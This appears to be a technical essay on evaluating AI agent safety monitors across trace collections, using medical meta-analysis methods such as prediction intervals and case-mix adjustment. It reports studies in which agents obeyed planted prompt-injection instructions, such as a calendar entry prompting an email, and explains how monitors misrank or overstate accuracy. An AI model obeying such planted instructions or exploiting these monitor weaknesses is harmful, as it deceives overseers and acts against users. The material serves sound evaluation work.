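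These results apply to agent monitors only indirectly, because most of the 105,000 texts are single prompts or documents and only about 1% are InjecAgent records. Monitors that read whole traces have more evidence to use, but also more potential shortcuts, such as the style of the tool names, the layout of the log or the phrasing of the AI model that wrote the synthetic data. Zheng and colleagues tested whether StepGuard relied on one shortcut, familiar tools, by removing from its first stage of training every trace with a tool whose description closely resembled one in the test collections. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so StepGuard was not relying on familiar tools, though its training data and ATBench still share a design.

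Testing whether a monitor transfers would mean training it on several trace collections, leaving out a different one each time. Fomin warns that if the datasets resemble one another, holding one out will make a detector look more transferable than it is. Monitors already rank in much the same order on R-Judge, ASSE Security and ATBench, so rotating among those three would probably overstate transfer. A test that also held out the AgentHarm steps would be much harder to pass. Medical researchers would report the spread of such results as a prediction interval, the range in which performance in one new setting is likely to fall.

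## Measuring how much a monitor varies across settings

When Zheng and colleagues tested AgentDoG on five collections, its accuracy averaged 65% but differed from that average by more than three points on every collection. The average therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on a sixth. Medical statisticians face this problem when they test a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals or studies. They estimate the model's average performance and how much it varies between sources, then use both to calculate a prediction interval for a new source.

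*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with 80 invented trials. The real trials' results differed by no more than chance would explain, while the invented trials' results varied widely in size and direction. A standard analysis gave both sets the same average and margin of error, because the larger number of invented trials made up for their greater variation. A doctor could reasonably expect the average effect at the next hospital based on the real trials, but would often be badly wrong to expect it based on the invented ones.

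### Calculating a prediction interval

The usual method is random-effects meta-analysis. It assumes that each site has its own true performance and that the measured score differs from it by chance, because any test uses a limited number of cases. The true values vary around an overall mean, μ, with variance τ² (tau squared). If τ² is zero, the sites' scores differ only by chance.

The accuracies below are those that Zheng and colleagues measured for AgentDoG, and the last two columns follow from them.

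| Collection | Cases | Accuracy | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 1,000 | 61.9% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| R-Judge | 564 | 88.7% | 2.06 | 0.13 |
| ASSE Security | 762 | 71.7% | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 1,220 | 53.7% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 416 | 51.2% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The calculation has seven steps.

1. **Convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds**, *y* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so the final interval can't go above 100%. Researchers often convert AUROC in the same way because its values tend to be skewed across studies, as *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* explains.
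2. **Find the within-site error**, *s*² = 1 / (*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of cases. For R-Judge, this is 1 / (564 × 0.887 × 0.113), or 0.018. Its square root is the standard error, 0.13.
3. **Measure the disagreement between sites.** Give each site a weight *w* = 1/*s*², take the weighted mean *ȳ*, and calculate *Q* = Σ*w*(*y* − *ȳ*)². If only chance separated *k* sites, *Q* would be around *k* − 1. For AgentDoG it is 225, compared with an expected 4.
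4. **Calculate I²**, the share of the variation in scores that chance doesn't explain: I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*. Here it is 221/225, or 98%.
5. **Estimate the between-site variance.** A common formula is τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*), which gives 221/637, or 0.35.
6. **Pool the scores.** The estimate of μ is a new weighted mean, with weights of 1/(*s*² + τ²). Its standard error, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of those weights. The 95% confidence interval is μ ± *t* × SE, where *t* is a multiplier that is about 2 for many sites and larger for few.
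7. **Calculate the prediction interval**, μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²). Higgins and colleagues proposed taking *t* from the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this choice as an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ² exactly.

AgentDoG's within-site errors are so small relative to the variation between collections that the weights in step 6 are nearly equal. The ordinary mean and standard deviation of the five log-odds, 0.734 and 0.818, are therefore sufficient. Five values give four degrees of freedom, so *t* is 2.776.

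- The confidence interval is 0.734 ± 2.776 × 0.818 / √5, or −0.28 to 1.75. Converted back to accuracy, that is 43% to 85%, around a mean of 68%.
- The prediction interval is 0.734 ± 2.776 × 0.818 × √(1 + 1/5), or −1.75 to 3.22. Converted back, that is 15% to 96%.

The mean is 68% rather than 65% because averaging log-odds gives a slightly different result from averaging percentages. The same calculation for StepGuard, which did much better on average, gives a prediction interval of 29% to 99%.

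The confidence interval estimates the average over all collections of this kind, so it narrows as researchers add collections. The prediction interval estimates where the result for a single new collection would fall. With 100 collections of the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to 64% to 71%, but the prediction interval would still run from 29% to 91%. A company about to use a monitor in one new place needs the prediction interval. Medical reviewers treat this interval as a sign of how well a model generalises, as in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, which covers models that predict 10-year risk of heart disease.

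I² depends on the number of cases as well as on how much accuracy varies, and *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses* points out that it can mislead when there are few studies. If each of the five collections had been a tenth of the size and AgentDoG had got the same accuracies, I² would have been 82% instead of 98%.

The shortcut gives every collection equal weight and counts within-site error as part of the variation between sites. It uses four degrees of freedom. With the three that Higgins and colleagues recommend, the prediction interval widens to between 11% and 97%. The shortcut also treats the collections as independent, although one team built both halves of TS-Bench, and it assumes that true log-odds follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only five values. Accuracy depends partly on the share of cases that are unsafe, so some of the spread comes from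 differences in that share between collections.

A sixth result, AgentDoG's 57% on the NVIDIA traces, falls inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that almost any result a monitor could plausibly get would too.

### Holding out one site at a time

Zheng and colleagues tested a finished model, AgentDoG. Researchers who have the training data from every site can also test how they build a model, using internal-external cross-validation. They leave out each site in turn, as Fomin did with datasets, train a model on the remaining sites and test it on the omitted one. They then pool the results with a random-effects meta-analysis. Debray and colleagues consider this more informative than splitting patients at random, because the two random halves of a large dataset differ only by chance.

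*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (De Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The model estimates a patient's risk of a poor outcome, from severe disability to death, at least three months later. It uses the patient's age, condition on admission, blood pressure history and brain scan, and the size and position of the burst blood vessel. The researchers had data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and hospital registries, and they built the model 14 times, leaving out one study each time.

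The model's AUROC was 0.77 in internal validation and 0.74 when pooled across the 14 left-out studies, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78. Although the pooled result was only slightly lower, the individual studies varied widely, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84 and an I² of 92%. A team that tested the model on only one of these studies could have concluded that it was barely better than guessing or that it was excellent, depending on the study.

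Calibration varied even more. The calibration intercept measures, in log-odds, whether a model's predicted risks are too low or too high overall. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The pooled intercept was −0.06, very close to ideal, but I² was 97%. The last column below shows the actual risk each intercept implies for patients whose predicted risk is 20%, assuming the error is the same size at every level of risk.

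| Left-out study | Patients | AUROC | Intercept | Actual risk when the model predicts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich Heine University trial | 60 | 0.75 | −1.40 | 6% |
| Utrecht registry | 433 | 0.76 | −1.03 | 8% |
| Tirilazad trials | 3,552 | 0.76 | −0.38 | 15% |
| Columbia University registry | 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 29% |
| University of Chicago registry | 75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 35% |
| All 14, pooled | 11,931 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 19% |

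The smallest study, with 60 patients, had the most extreme intercept, but its confidence interval was wide (−2.08 to −0.71), so chance may have exaggerated it. The Tirilazad trials and the Columbia registry are both large, and their intercepts have narrow confidence intervals on opposite sides of zero, so chance can't explain the difference between them. Four of the five studies in the table have nearly the same AUROC but very different intercepts, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

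De Winkel and colleagues didn't calculate a prediction interval for the intercept, but their figures imply one of about −1.3 to 1.2. At a new hospital, a predicted risk of 20% could therefore mean an actual risk from 6% to 45%. The true spread may be larger. Some studies never recorded certain predictors, and the researchers estimated the missing values from all the studies together, which could have made the sites look more alike.

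De Winkel and colleagues acknowledge two practical drawbacks of internal-external cross-validation: it requires a large dataset with enough patients at each site, and it isn't an independent check, because the people who built the model usually run it. The method also tests 14 slightly different models, none of which is the final one. If the data aren't available, de Winkel and colleagues suggest several smaller external validations, each of which tests a different kind of change. For agent monitors this is often the only option, since outsiders can run a finished monitor on new traces but rarely have the data and computing power to retrain it repeatedly.

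### A sepsis model at hospitals its developer did not choose

Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used by many American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

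Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

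A result from one hospital could be an exception, so Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at nine connected US hospitals, on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates (about 12%), and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates (4.0% and 4.8%).

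*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled these ten hospitals with a later Michigan test. The mean AUROC was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70, I² 99.7%). The 11 results imply a prediction interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.78 for another hospital, so even the bottom of Epic's reported range would be an unusually good result there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other published tests range from 0.47 to 0.83, slightly beyond both ends of that interval.

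Epic's figure may have been right for its own sites, as one of the researchers behind the 2021 test said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researcher attributed the disagreement to how the two sides defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Buyers of agent monitors face the same problem when definitions of "unsafe" differ.

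A correct average can also hide wide variation. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 found at Epic's own sites. But the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across 15 groups of patients, and the lowest figure came from a group of 500 people with COVID-19.

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune with their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new model beat the old version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within that range. But even after local tuning, the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system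 and 37 at another.

### Published collections are not a random sample

AgentDoG's five test collections were built to cover particular dangers, and Zheng and colleagues chose them from what was available rather than at random. A formula based on a spread of sites may therefore not apply to an assistant in an office.

Higgins and colleagues consider this a common misunderstanding of the method. Medical trials aren't a random sample either, because researchers design each one in light of earlier results. In their view, the analysis needs only a judgement called exchangeability. Before seeing the results, the analyst must expect the sites' true values to be similar but not identical, and have no reason to predict which will be higher. If there is a known reason to expect a difference, the judgement can apply only to the differences that remain after accounting for it.

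This answer is good in principle, but AgentDoG's five collections don't meet the condition very well. AgentDoG was designed to judge whole traces, and two of the collections contain single steps, so an informed person could have guessed that it would score lower on those two. The three collections of whole traces are easier to defend as a group. Their mean score is 76%, but with only three values the prediction interval runs from 5% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful.

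Even a perfect analysis of published collections would only estimate how a monitor would score on another published collection. In live settings, companies' agents mostly do routine work and real attackers can adapt to the monitor. These settings probably differ from the five collections in more ways than the collections differ from each other, so the interval is likely to understate the uncertainty about a deployment. The choice of tests can also introduce bias. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would inflate a pooled score. AgentDoG's score could instead be biased downward, because Zheng and colleagues were comparing it with their own monitor.

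These good reasons to distrust the interval apply even more strongly to the average on its own. Anyone who applies the 65% figure to a new agent also assumes that the five collections are representative, and ignores how much the results differ between them.

### Why five sites are too few

A standard deviation estimated from five values is very uncertain. Even if the true values follow a bell curve, the real standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which for AgentDoG is 0.49 to 2.35 in log-odds. With 20 sites, the range would narrow to 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate.

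With so few sites, one result can dominate the variance estimate. In the AgentDoG example, R-Judge accounts for two thirds of the squared deviations. Without it, the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.16, and the prediction interval from the other four collections is 27% to 86%. AgentDoG's accuracy on R-Judge, 88.7%, is just above that range. R-Judge is the most extreme of the five, so this is not a fair test of the method, but a company with only the other four results would have had no warning of an accuracy that high.

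The prediction interval also depends on the formula used to estimate τ². Step 5 used the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, which was 0.35. The Paule-Mandel estimate, also standard, is 0.65 for the same data. With three degrees of freedom, the prediction interval is 21% to 94% using the first estimate and 11% to 97% using the second. The practical conclusion is the same here, but with a smaller spread the choice of formula could determine whether a monitor appeared acceptable.

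Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to test prediction intervals. With few studies, the method that Higgins and colleagues proposed doesn't achieve the intended 95% coverage, even on average. A newer method based on repeated simulation can reach that average with as few as three studies, but the coverage of individual intervals still varies. When studies are few, most intervals cover nearly all of the possible true values, but a minority cover far fewer, and a reader can't tell which kind a published interval is. We therefore can't conclude that 95% of future collections will give AgentDoG an accuracy between 15% and 96%.

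Doubling the 3,962 cases in the five collections would leave the prediction interval almost unchanged, because within-site error makes up only about 1% of the variance in AgentDoG's log-odds. Testing 100 traces from each of 20 different agents or workplaces would take about half as many cases as the five collections contain now and give a much better estimate of the spread. It would also provide enough sites to start looking for reasons for the differences, which Higgins and colleagues recommend where possible. In the sepsis studies, an obvious explanation to check first was the kinds of patients at each hospital, and the equivalent for a monitor is the mix of safe and unsafe cases.

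## How the mix of cases changes a monitor's score

A monitor can score differently on two collections of traces even if it judges each kind of case equally well in both. Suppose a monitor distinguishes unsafe traces from routine office work with an AUROC of 0.99, but distinguishes them from traces in which the agent resisted an attack with an AUROC of only 0.70. If 90% of the safe traces in a collection are routine and the rest are resisted attacks, the monitor's overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 0.96. If only 30% are routine, it is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.70, or about 0.79.

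The arithmetic is this simple because AUROC is a share of pairs. Let *q*ⱼ be the share of safe traces that belong to kind *j*, and *A*ⱼ the AUROC against that kind alone. Then

AUROC = Σ *q*ⱼ*A*ⱼ

If the unsafe traces also come in several kinds, with shares *p*ᵢ, the formula becomes AUROC = ΣΣ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ. So anyone who builds a trace collection can raise a monitor's AUROC by adding safe traces that the monitor easily distinguishes from unsafe ones. Medical statisticians call the make-up of a set of cases its case mix.

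### Adjusting a published result to a new mix

A company that knows its own case mix can use the same formula to adjust a test result.

1. Sort the test traces into kinds that differ in difficulty.
2. Calculate the AUROC for each combination of an unsafe kind and a safe kind.
3. Estimate how common each kind is in the company's own traces.
4. Average the AUROCs from step 2 using the shares from step 3.

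The invented figures below are for a collection in which each kind makes up half of its class.

| | Against routine work | Against resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed a planted instruction | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Agent obeyed a harmful request | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The collection's overall AUROC is the plain average, 0.86. In an office where 95% of safe traces are routine and 80% of unsafe ones involve planted instructions, the AUROC would be 0.97. Error rates can be adjusted the same way. A monitor that flags 2% of routine traces and 30% of resisted attacks has a false-positive rate of 16% on the collection and 3.4% in the office.

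The adjusted figure can be wrong if the sorting in step 1 misses a characteristic that goes along with larger or smaller errors. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for such characteristics. For example, if long traces are harder to judge and the office's routine traces are longer than the collection's, the adjusted figure will be too high, even though the share of routine traces is right. Step 3 is also difficult for the unsafe kinds, because most companies will have found few unsafe traces of their own.

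### Measuring how different two sets of cases are

Medical researchers often lack a clear list of case types, so they measure the overall difference in case mix. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose two ways to do this.

One way to compare the mix of cases in two samples is to compare the spread of predicted risks. If every patient's risk is between 18% and 22%, even a perfect model can barely rank them, because patients who fall ill hardly differ from patients who don't. Ranking is easy when risks run from 1% to 90%. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds. A larger standard deviation in the new sample means the AUROC should rise if the model still works.

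The other is a membership model, which predicts whether a patient came from the development or the validation sample. Researchers pool the patients from both samples and fit the model using their characteristics and outcomes. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the samples are nearly interchangeable, and a high one means that they differ.

Debray and colleagues tried both on a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg.

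| Sample | Patients | With a clot | AUROC of membership model | AUROC of clot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Study 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Study 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Study 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Study 1's sample closely resembled the development sample, so its result is weak evidence of whether the model would work elsewhere. Studies 2 and 3 had different patients and a wider spread of predicted risks, and the AUROC rose as expected. Their results are better evidence that the model transfers, although its predicted risks were too low in Study 3. Predicted risks can also be inaccurate when the case mix is similar. In Study 1, a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 13%.

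Riley and colleagues point to this recommendation in their guidance because most external validations use whatever data are convenient. For monitors, a company can fit a membership model to distinguish a published collection of traces from its own. Fomin trained a similar classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. But a classifier that reads whole traces could probably separate almost any two collections by their tool names or log layout, whether or not these affect the monitor. It would be more useful to fit the membership model on a few characteristics that plausibly make a trace harder to judge, such as its length, the types of tool and whether the agent read outside content. Debray and colleagues warn that the model's result depends strongly on which characteristics are chosen.

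They also need individual records from the development sample, which outsiders often can't get, so they ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the predicted log-odds. Developers whose monitors return scores could do this with almost no extra work.

A membership model can also supply weights for individual cases. Suppose a company mixes equal numbers of test traces and its own traces. If the model gives a test trace a 75% chance of being the company's, the trace gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. A test trace with a 20% chance gets 0.25. In the adjusted AUROC, each pair counts for the product of its two traces' weights. The company doesn't need to label its own traces, provided that the model uses only the traces' characteristics and similar traces are equally likely to be unsafe in the test set and at the company.

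de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues tested weights of this type in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. In their simulations, the adjusted AUROC was unbiased only when the weighting model allowed for curved relationships and when the test sample covered every kind of patient in the target population. ATBench fails the second condition for most offices, because no set of weights can turn its safe traces, all of them resisted attacks, into routine work.

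### What AUROC to expect if the model is still correct

When an AUROC falls in a new setting, either the cases there are harder to rank or the model works less well. Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues introduced the model-based c-statistic, which helps separate these explanations, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*. This statistic is the AUROC (called the c-statistic in medicine) that a model would have on the new cases if all its probabilities were correct.

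The calculation uses the new cases' predicted probabilities but not their outcomes. If the probabilities are correct, the chance that case *i* is unsafe and case *j* is safe is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ). The model-based c-statistic is therefore

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) over the pairs with *p*ᵢ > *p*ⱼ, divided by Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) over all pairs,

with ties counting as half. For three traces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.71/1.82, or 0.94. For 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.96/1.52, or 0.63. A monitor with perfect probabilities would look excellent on the first three traces and poor on the other three.

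*Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) illustrates the use of this figure with a model that has an AUROC of 0.740 in the population used to develop it. The paper then describes four hypothetical new populations. The last value in the table follows from the second row, which has the same spread of cases.

| New population | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|
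| Same as before | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Cases more alike | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Predictor less informative | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The observed AUROC is the same in the second and third rows, but the model has become wrong only in the third, as the gap between the two columns shows.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, applied the method to a model that uses age, movement response and pupil reaction to predict whether patients with head injuries will die within six months. The model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial they used to develop it, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. The change from 0.71 to the model-based figure is roughly the effect of case mix, and the rest of the change is the effect of the model fitting the new patients better or worse. These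 two effects combined very differently across six of the studies.

| Study | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Effect of case mix | Effect of model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

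SLIN and HIT II have nearly the same AUROC, slightly below 0.71. In SLIN, the patients were more alike, and the model worked about as well as before. In HIT II, the patients varied more, which should have raised the AUROC to 0.77, but the model fitted them badly. HIT I's AUROC of 0.72 is the easiest of the six to mistake for a successful transfer. A model with the same predictors and newly fitted weights reached 0.79 there.

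A rival method that compared only the AUROCs gave no evidence of a difference in 10 of the 14 studies, but Nieboer and colleagues concluded that the model's weights were substantially wrong in eight of those ten. In a simulation they ran, the model's AUROC was 0.92 in both the old and new populations, though a correct model would have reached 0.96 in the new one. A monitor could fail in a similar way on a second collection and still keep its AUROC if that collection is easier.

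The worst result in the brain haemorrhage study from the previous section is another example of model failure. In one trial, the observed AUROC was 0.52 and the model-based figure was 0.78. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, use the change in the model-based figure to measure the effect of case mix. By this measure, case mix had little effect here, because the model-based figure was 0.77 at internal validation, though de Winkel and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to case mix. The model's predictions had almost no relation to outcomes, since the actual log-odds rose by only about 0.1 for each one-point rise in predicted log-odds.

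### Which of these methods need real probabilities

Not every method works with a monitor that returns only a verdict or an uncalibrated score.

| Method | What the monitor must supply |
|---|---|
| Adjusting error rates by kind of case | Verdicts |
| Membership model | Nothing |
| Adjusting AUROC by kind of case or by weights | Scores that rank cases |
| Comparing the spread of predicted risks | Scores on a fixed scale, ideally probabilities |
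| Model-based c-statistic | Probabilities that were accurate in the original setting |

The last requirement is strict. A monitor that scores half its traces 0.99 and the other half 0.01 has a model-based AUROC of 0.99, even if it puts a third of them on the wrong side. The gap between 0.99 and its observed AUROC would show only that the monitor was overconfident, which could have been true from the start. Sadatsafavi and colleagues distorted a model's probabilities in several ways without changing their order, and the observed AUROC stayed at 0.740 while the model-based curve generally moved. The developer would therefore have to calibrate the scores on the original collection first.

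The method can also miss a model whose predicted odds are all too high by the same factor, because the observed and model-based curves stay very close. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore also check whether the average predicted risk matches the share of cases with the outcome. They prove that a model that passes both checks in the whole population is calibrated.

### Detecting an attack and predicting that the agent will obey it

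The mix of cases used in training can affect what a monitor learns to detect. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, October 2026) studies monitors that try to predict an agent's unsafe action before it happens. The paper distinguishes exposure, where the agent has read a planted instruction, from commitment, where it goes on to obey the instruction. In one case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and the agent finds an instruction in the calendar to send an email first and sends it.

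The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo. Sinha combined 40 office tasks with six planted goals to get 240 attacked cases, and added the 40 tasks without an attack. The model obeyed the planted instruction in 141 of the attacked cases and did not in the other 99. Sinha labelled a case unsafe if the model's first tool call used a tool that the attacker's goal required. Each case had three steps, with the action at the third, so a warning could come at most two steps early.

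One monitor was a probe that scored each case by whether the model's internal values were closer to the average for unsafe cases or the average for safe ones. Another used short descriptions of those values written by a second model. Sinha first trained both in the usual way, to distinguish unsafe cases from all others, and tested them on cases left out of training.

| AUROC | Probe | Written descriptions |
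|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases against all safe cases | 0.736 | 0.950 |
| Obeyed against resisted attacks | 0.629 | 0.934 |
| The same, using only steps before the action | 0.672 | 0.556 |
| Resisted attacks against cases with no attack | 1.000 | 0.817 |

The probe detected attacks perfectly but was poor at predicting whether the agent would obey them. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 cases where the agent had resisted. The monitor that read descriptions looked much better overall, but it lost nearly all its ability to predict obedience without the action step.

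The weighted-average formula reproduces the probe's overall score. Of the 139 safe cases, 99 were resisted attacks and 40 had no attack, so the formula gives 99/139 × 0.629 + 40/139 × 1.00 = 0.736. The 1.00 assumes that the probe ranked every unsafe case above every case with no attack. If 95% of the safe cases had contained no attack, the same probe would have scored 0.98. A buyer who saw only that score would not know that the probe could hardly tell a successful attack from a failed one.

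Sinha then retrained the monitors on attacked cases only, so they could no longer rely on whether an attack was present, and gave them only the steps before the action. Sinha also added a stronger probe, which learns a weight for each internal value, and two simple classifiers that count words in the text the agent had read, and asked Qwen itself to forecast whether it would comply. The table gives AUROCs among attacked cases.

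| Monitor | Original cases | User tasks kept apart | Four new attack templates | Travel tools | Both new sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.837 | 0.724 |
| Weighted probe | 0.853 | 0.795 | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.529 |
| Word counts, weighted | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| Word counts, naive Bayes | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.599 | 0.372 | 0.599 |
| Written descriptions | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
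| Qwen's own forecast | 0.615 | – | 0.442 | 0.641 | – |

Retraining clearly helped, but Sinha's claim that the choice of training cases was the main bottleneck is a little too strong. The simple probe's score rose from 0.672 to 0.763 with retraining. The further rise to 0.853 came from a better probe, and Sinha didn't report that probe's score under the original training. The internal values also had no clear advantage over the text, since weighted word counts did just as well on the original cases.

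None of these monitors was ready to block actions. To catch 90% of the attacks the agent obeyed, the weighted probe would also have flagged 34% of the attacks it resisted, and the simple probe 63%. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained monitors raise false alarms on ordinary work, which was not in their training data. In practice, they would have to run after another monitor had detected an attack.

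### New templates, new tools and other models

The transfer results in the table are encouraging for the simple probe, but they rest on few unsafe cases. The four new attack templates produced 33 unsafe cases out of 160 attacked cases, and 26 of the 33 came from a single template. The travel tools produced 15 out of 140. The 95% interval for the simple probe was 0.65 to 0.85 on the templates and 0.75 to 0.92 on the travel tools. Sinha chose the simple probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, so they look somewhat better than results from a fresh test would. Qwen followed none of the 249 attacks on banking and messaging tools, so those attacks couldn't test the monitors.

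When Sinha pooled the two new sets, the simple probe's AUROC dropped to 0.724, below its score on either one. Half of the 12,096 unsafe-safe pairs in the pooled data match a case from one set with a case from the other. To produce the pooled figure, the probe must have ranked only about 67% of these mixed pairs correctly. Its scores were higher in one set than in the other for reasons unrelated to danger. A company that monitors several agents with one threshold would have the same problem, even if the monitor ranked each agent's traces well.

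Sinha repeated the experiment on two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 480 attacked cases each. With the usual training, the simple probe on Mistral predicted obedience fairly well (AUROC 0.835) but ranked attack-free cases as more dangerous than resisted attacks, which gave it an AUROC of 0.282 for detecting exposure. Sinha notes that 313 of Mistral's 353 safe cases were resisted attacks, so the probe could easily have learned to associate some signs of an attack with safety. But the training mix can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo's proportion was almost the same (279 of 319) and its probe detected both exposure (0.957) and obedience (0.785).

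The OLMo results also weaken the case for retraining. On attacked cases only, the simple probe reached 0.792, barely above 0.785, while the weighted probe reached 0.912. The case for reporting the two abilities separately is much stronger, because an overall AUROC would have hidden one weakness on Qwen and a different one on Mistral.

Sinha presents the work partly as a possible explanation for negative results by Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) in *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action*. According to Sinha, they found a signal in a model's internal values that perfectly separated two sets of cases built to differ, with an AUROC of 1.000. The signal appeared in none of the 143 contexts recorded before the model's turn, and in none of the 342 where the researchers had supplied the start of its reply, although the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour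 had an AUROC of 0.801.

Sinha did not rerun their data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The two papers may also disagree less than their titles suggest. An AUROC of 0.801 is close to the 0.795 that Sinha's weighted probe achieved on unfamiliar user tasks. Both papers found that a probe can separate attacked from clean cases perfectly and still predict poorly what the agent will do. All of Sinha's cases come from one benchmark, with attackers who did not adapt to the monitor, so the AUROCs are probably higher than they would be in use.

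### When calibration should hold and when ranking should

A change in case mix need not harm every aspect of performance. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that the effect depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors.

In prognosis, the predictors usually help cause the outcome, as age and diabetes contribute to heart attacks. A diabetes clinic and a general practice see different patients, but patients with the same characteristics should have the same risk in both. A model calibrated in one should therefore stay calibrated in the other, although its AUROC will change with the spread of risks. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the signs. A stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but a stroke should look the same on a brain scan in both. A model moved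 from the hospital to the centre should therefore keep its AUROC, but its predicted probabilities will be too low because strokes are more common there.

If a third factor causes both the predictors and the outcome, and that factor varies between places, a model can lose both its calibration and its ranking ability. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so a model that predicts cancer from yellow fingers could lose both where smoking is rarer.

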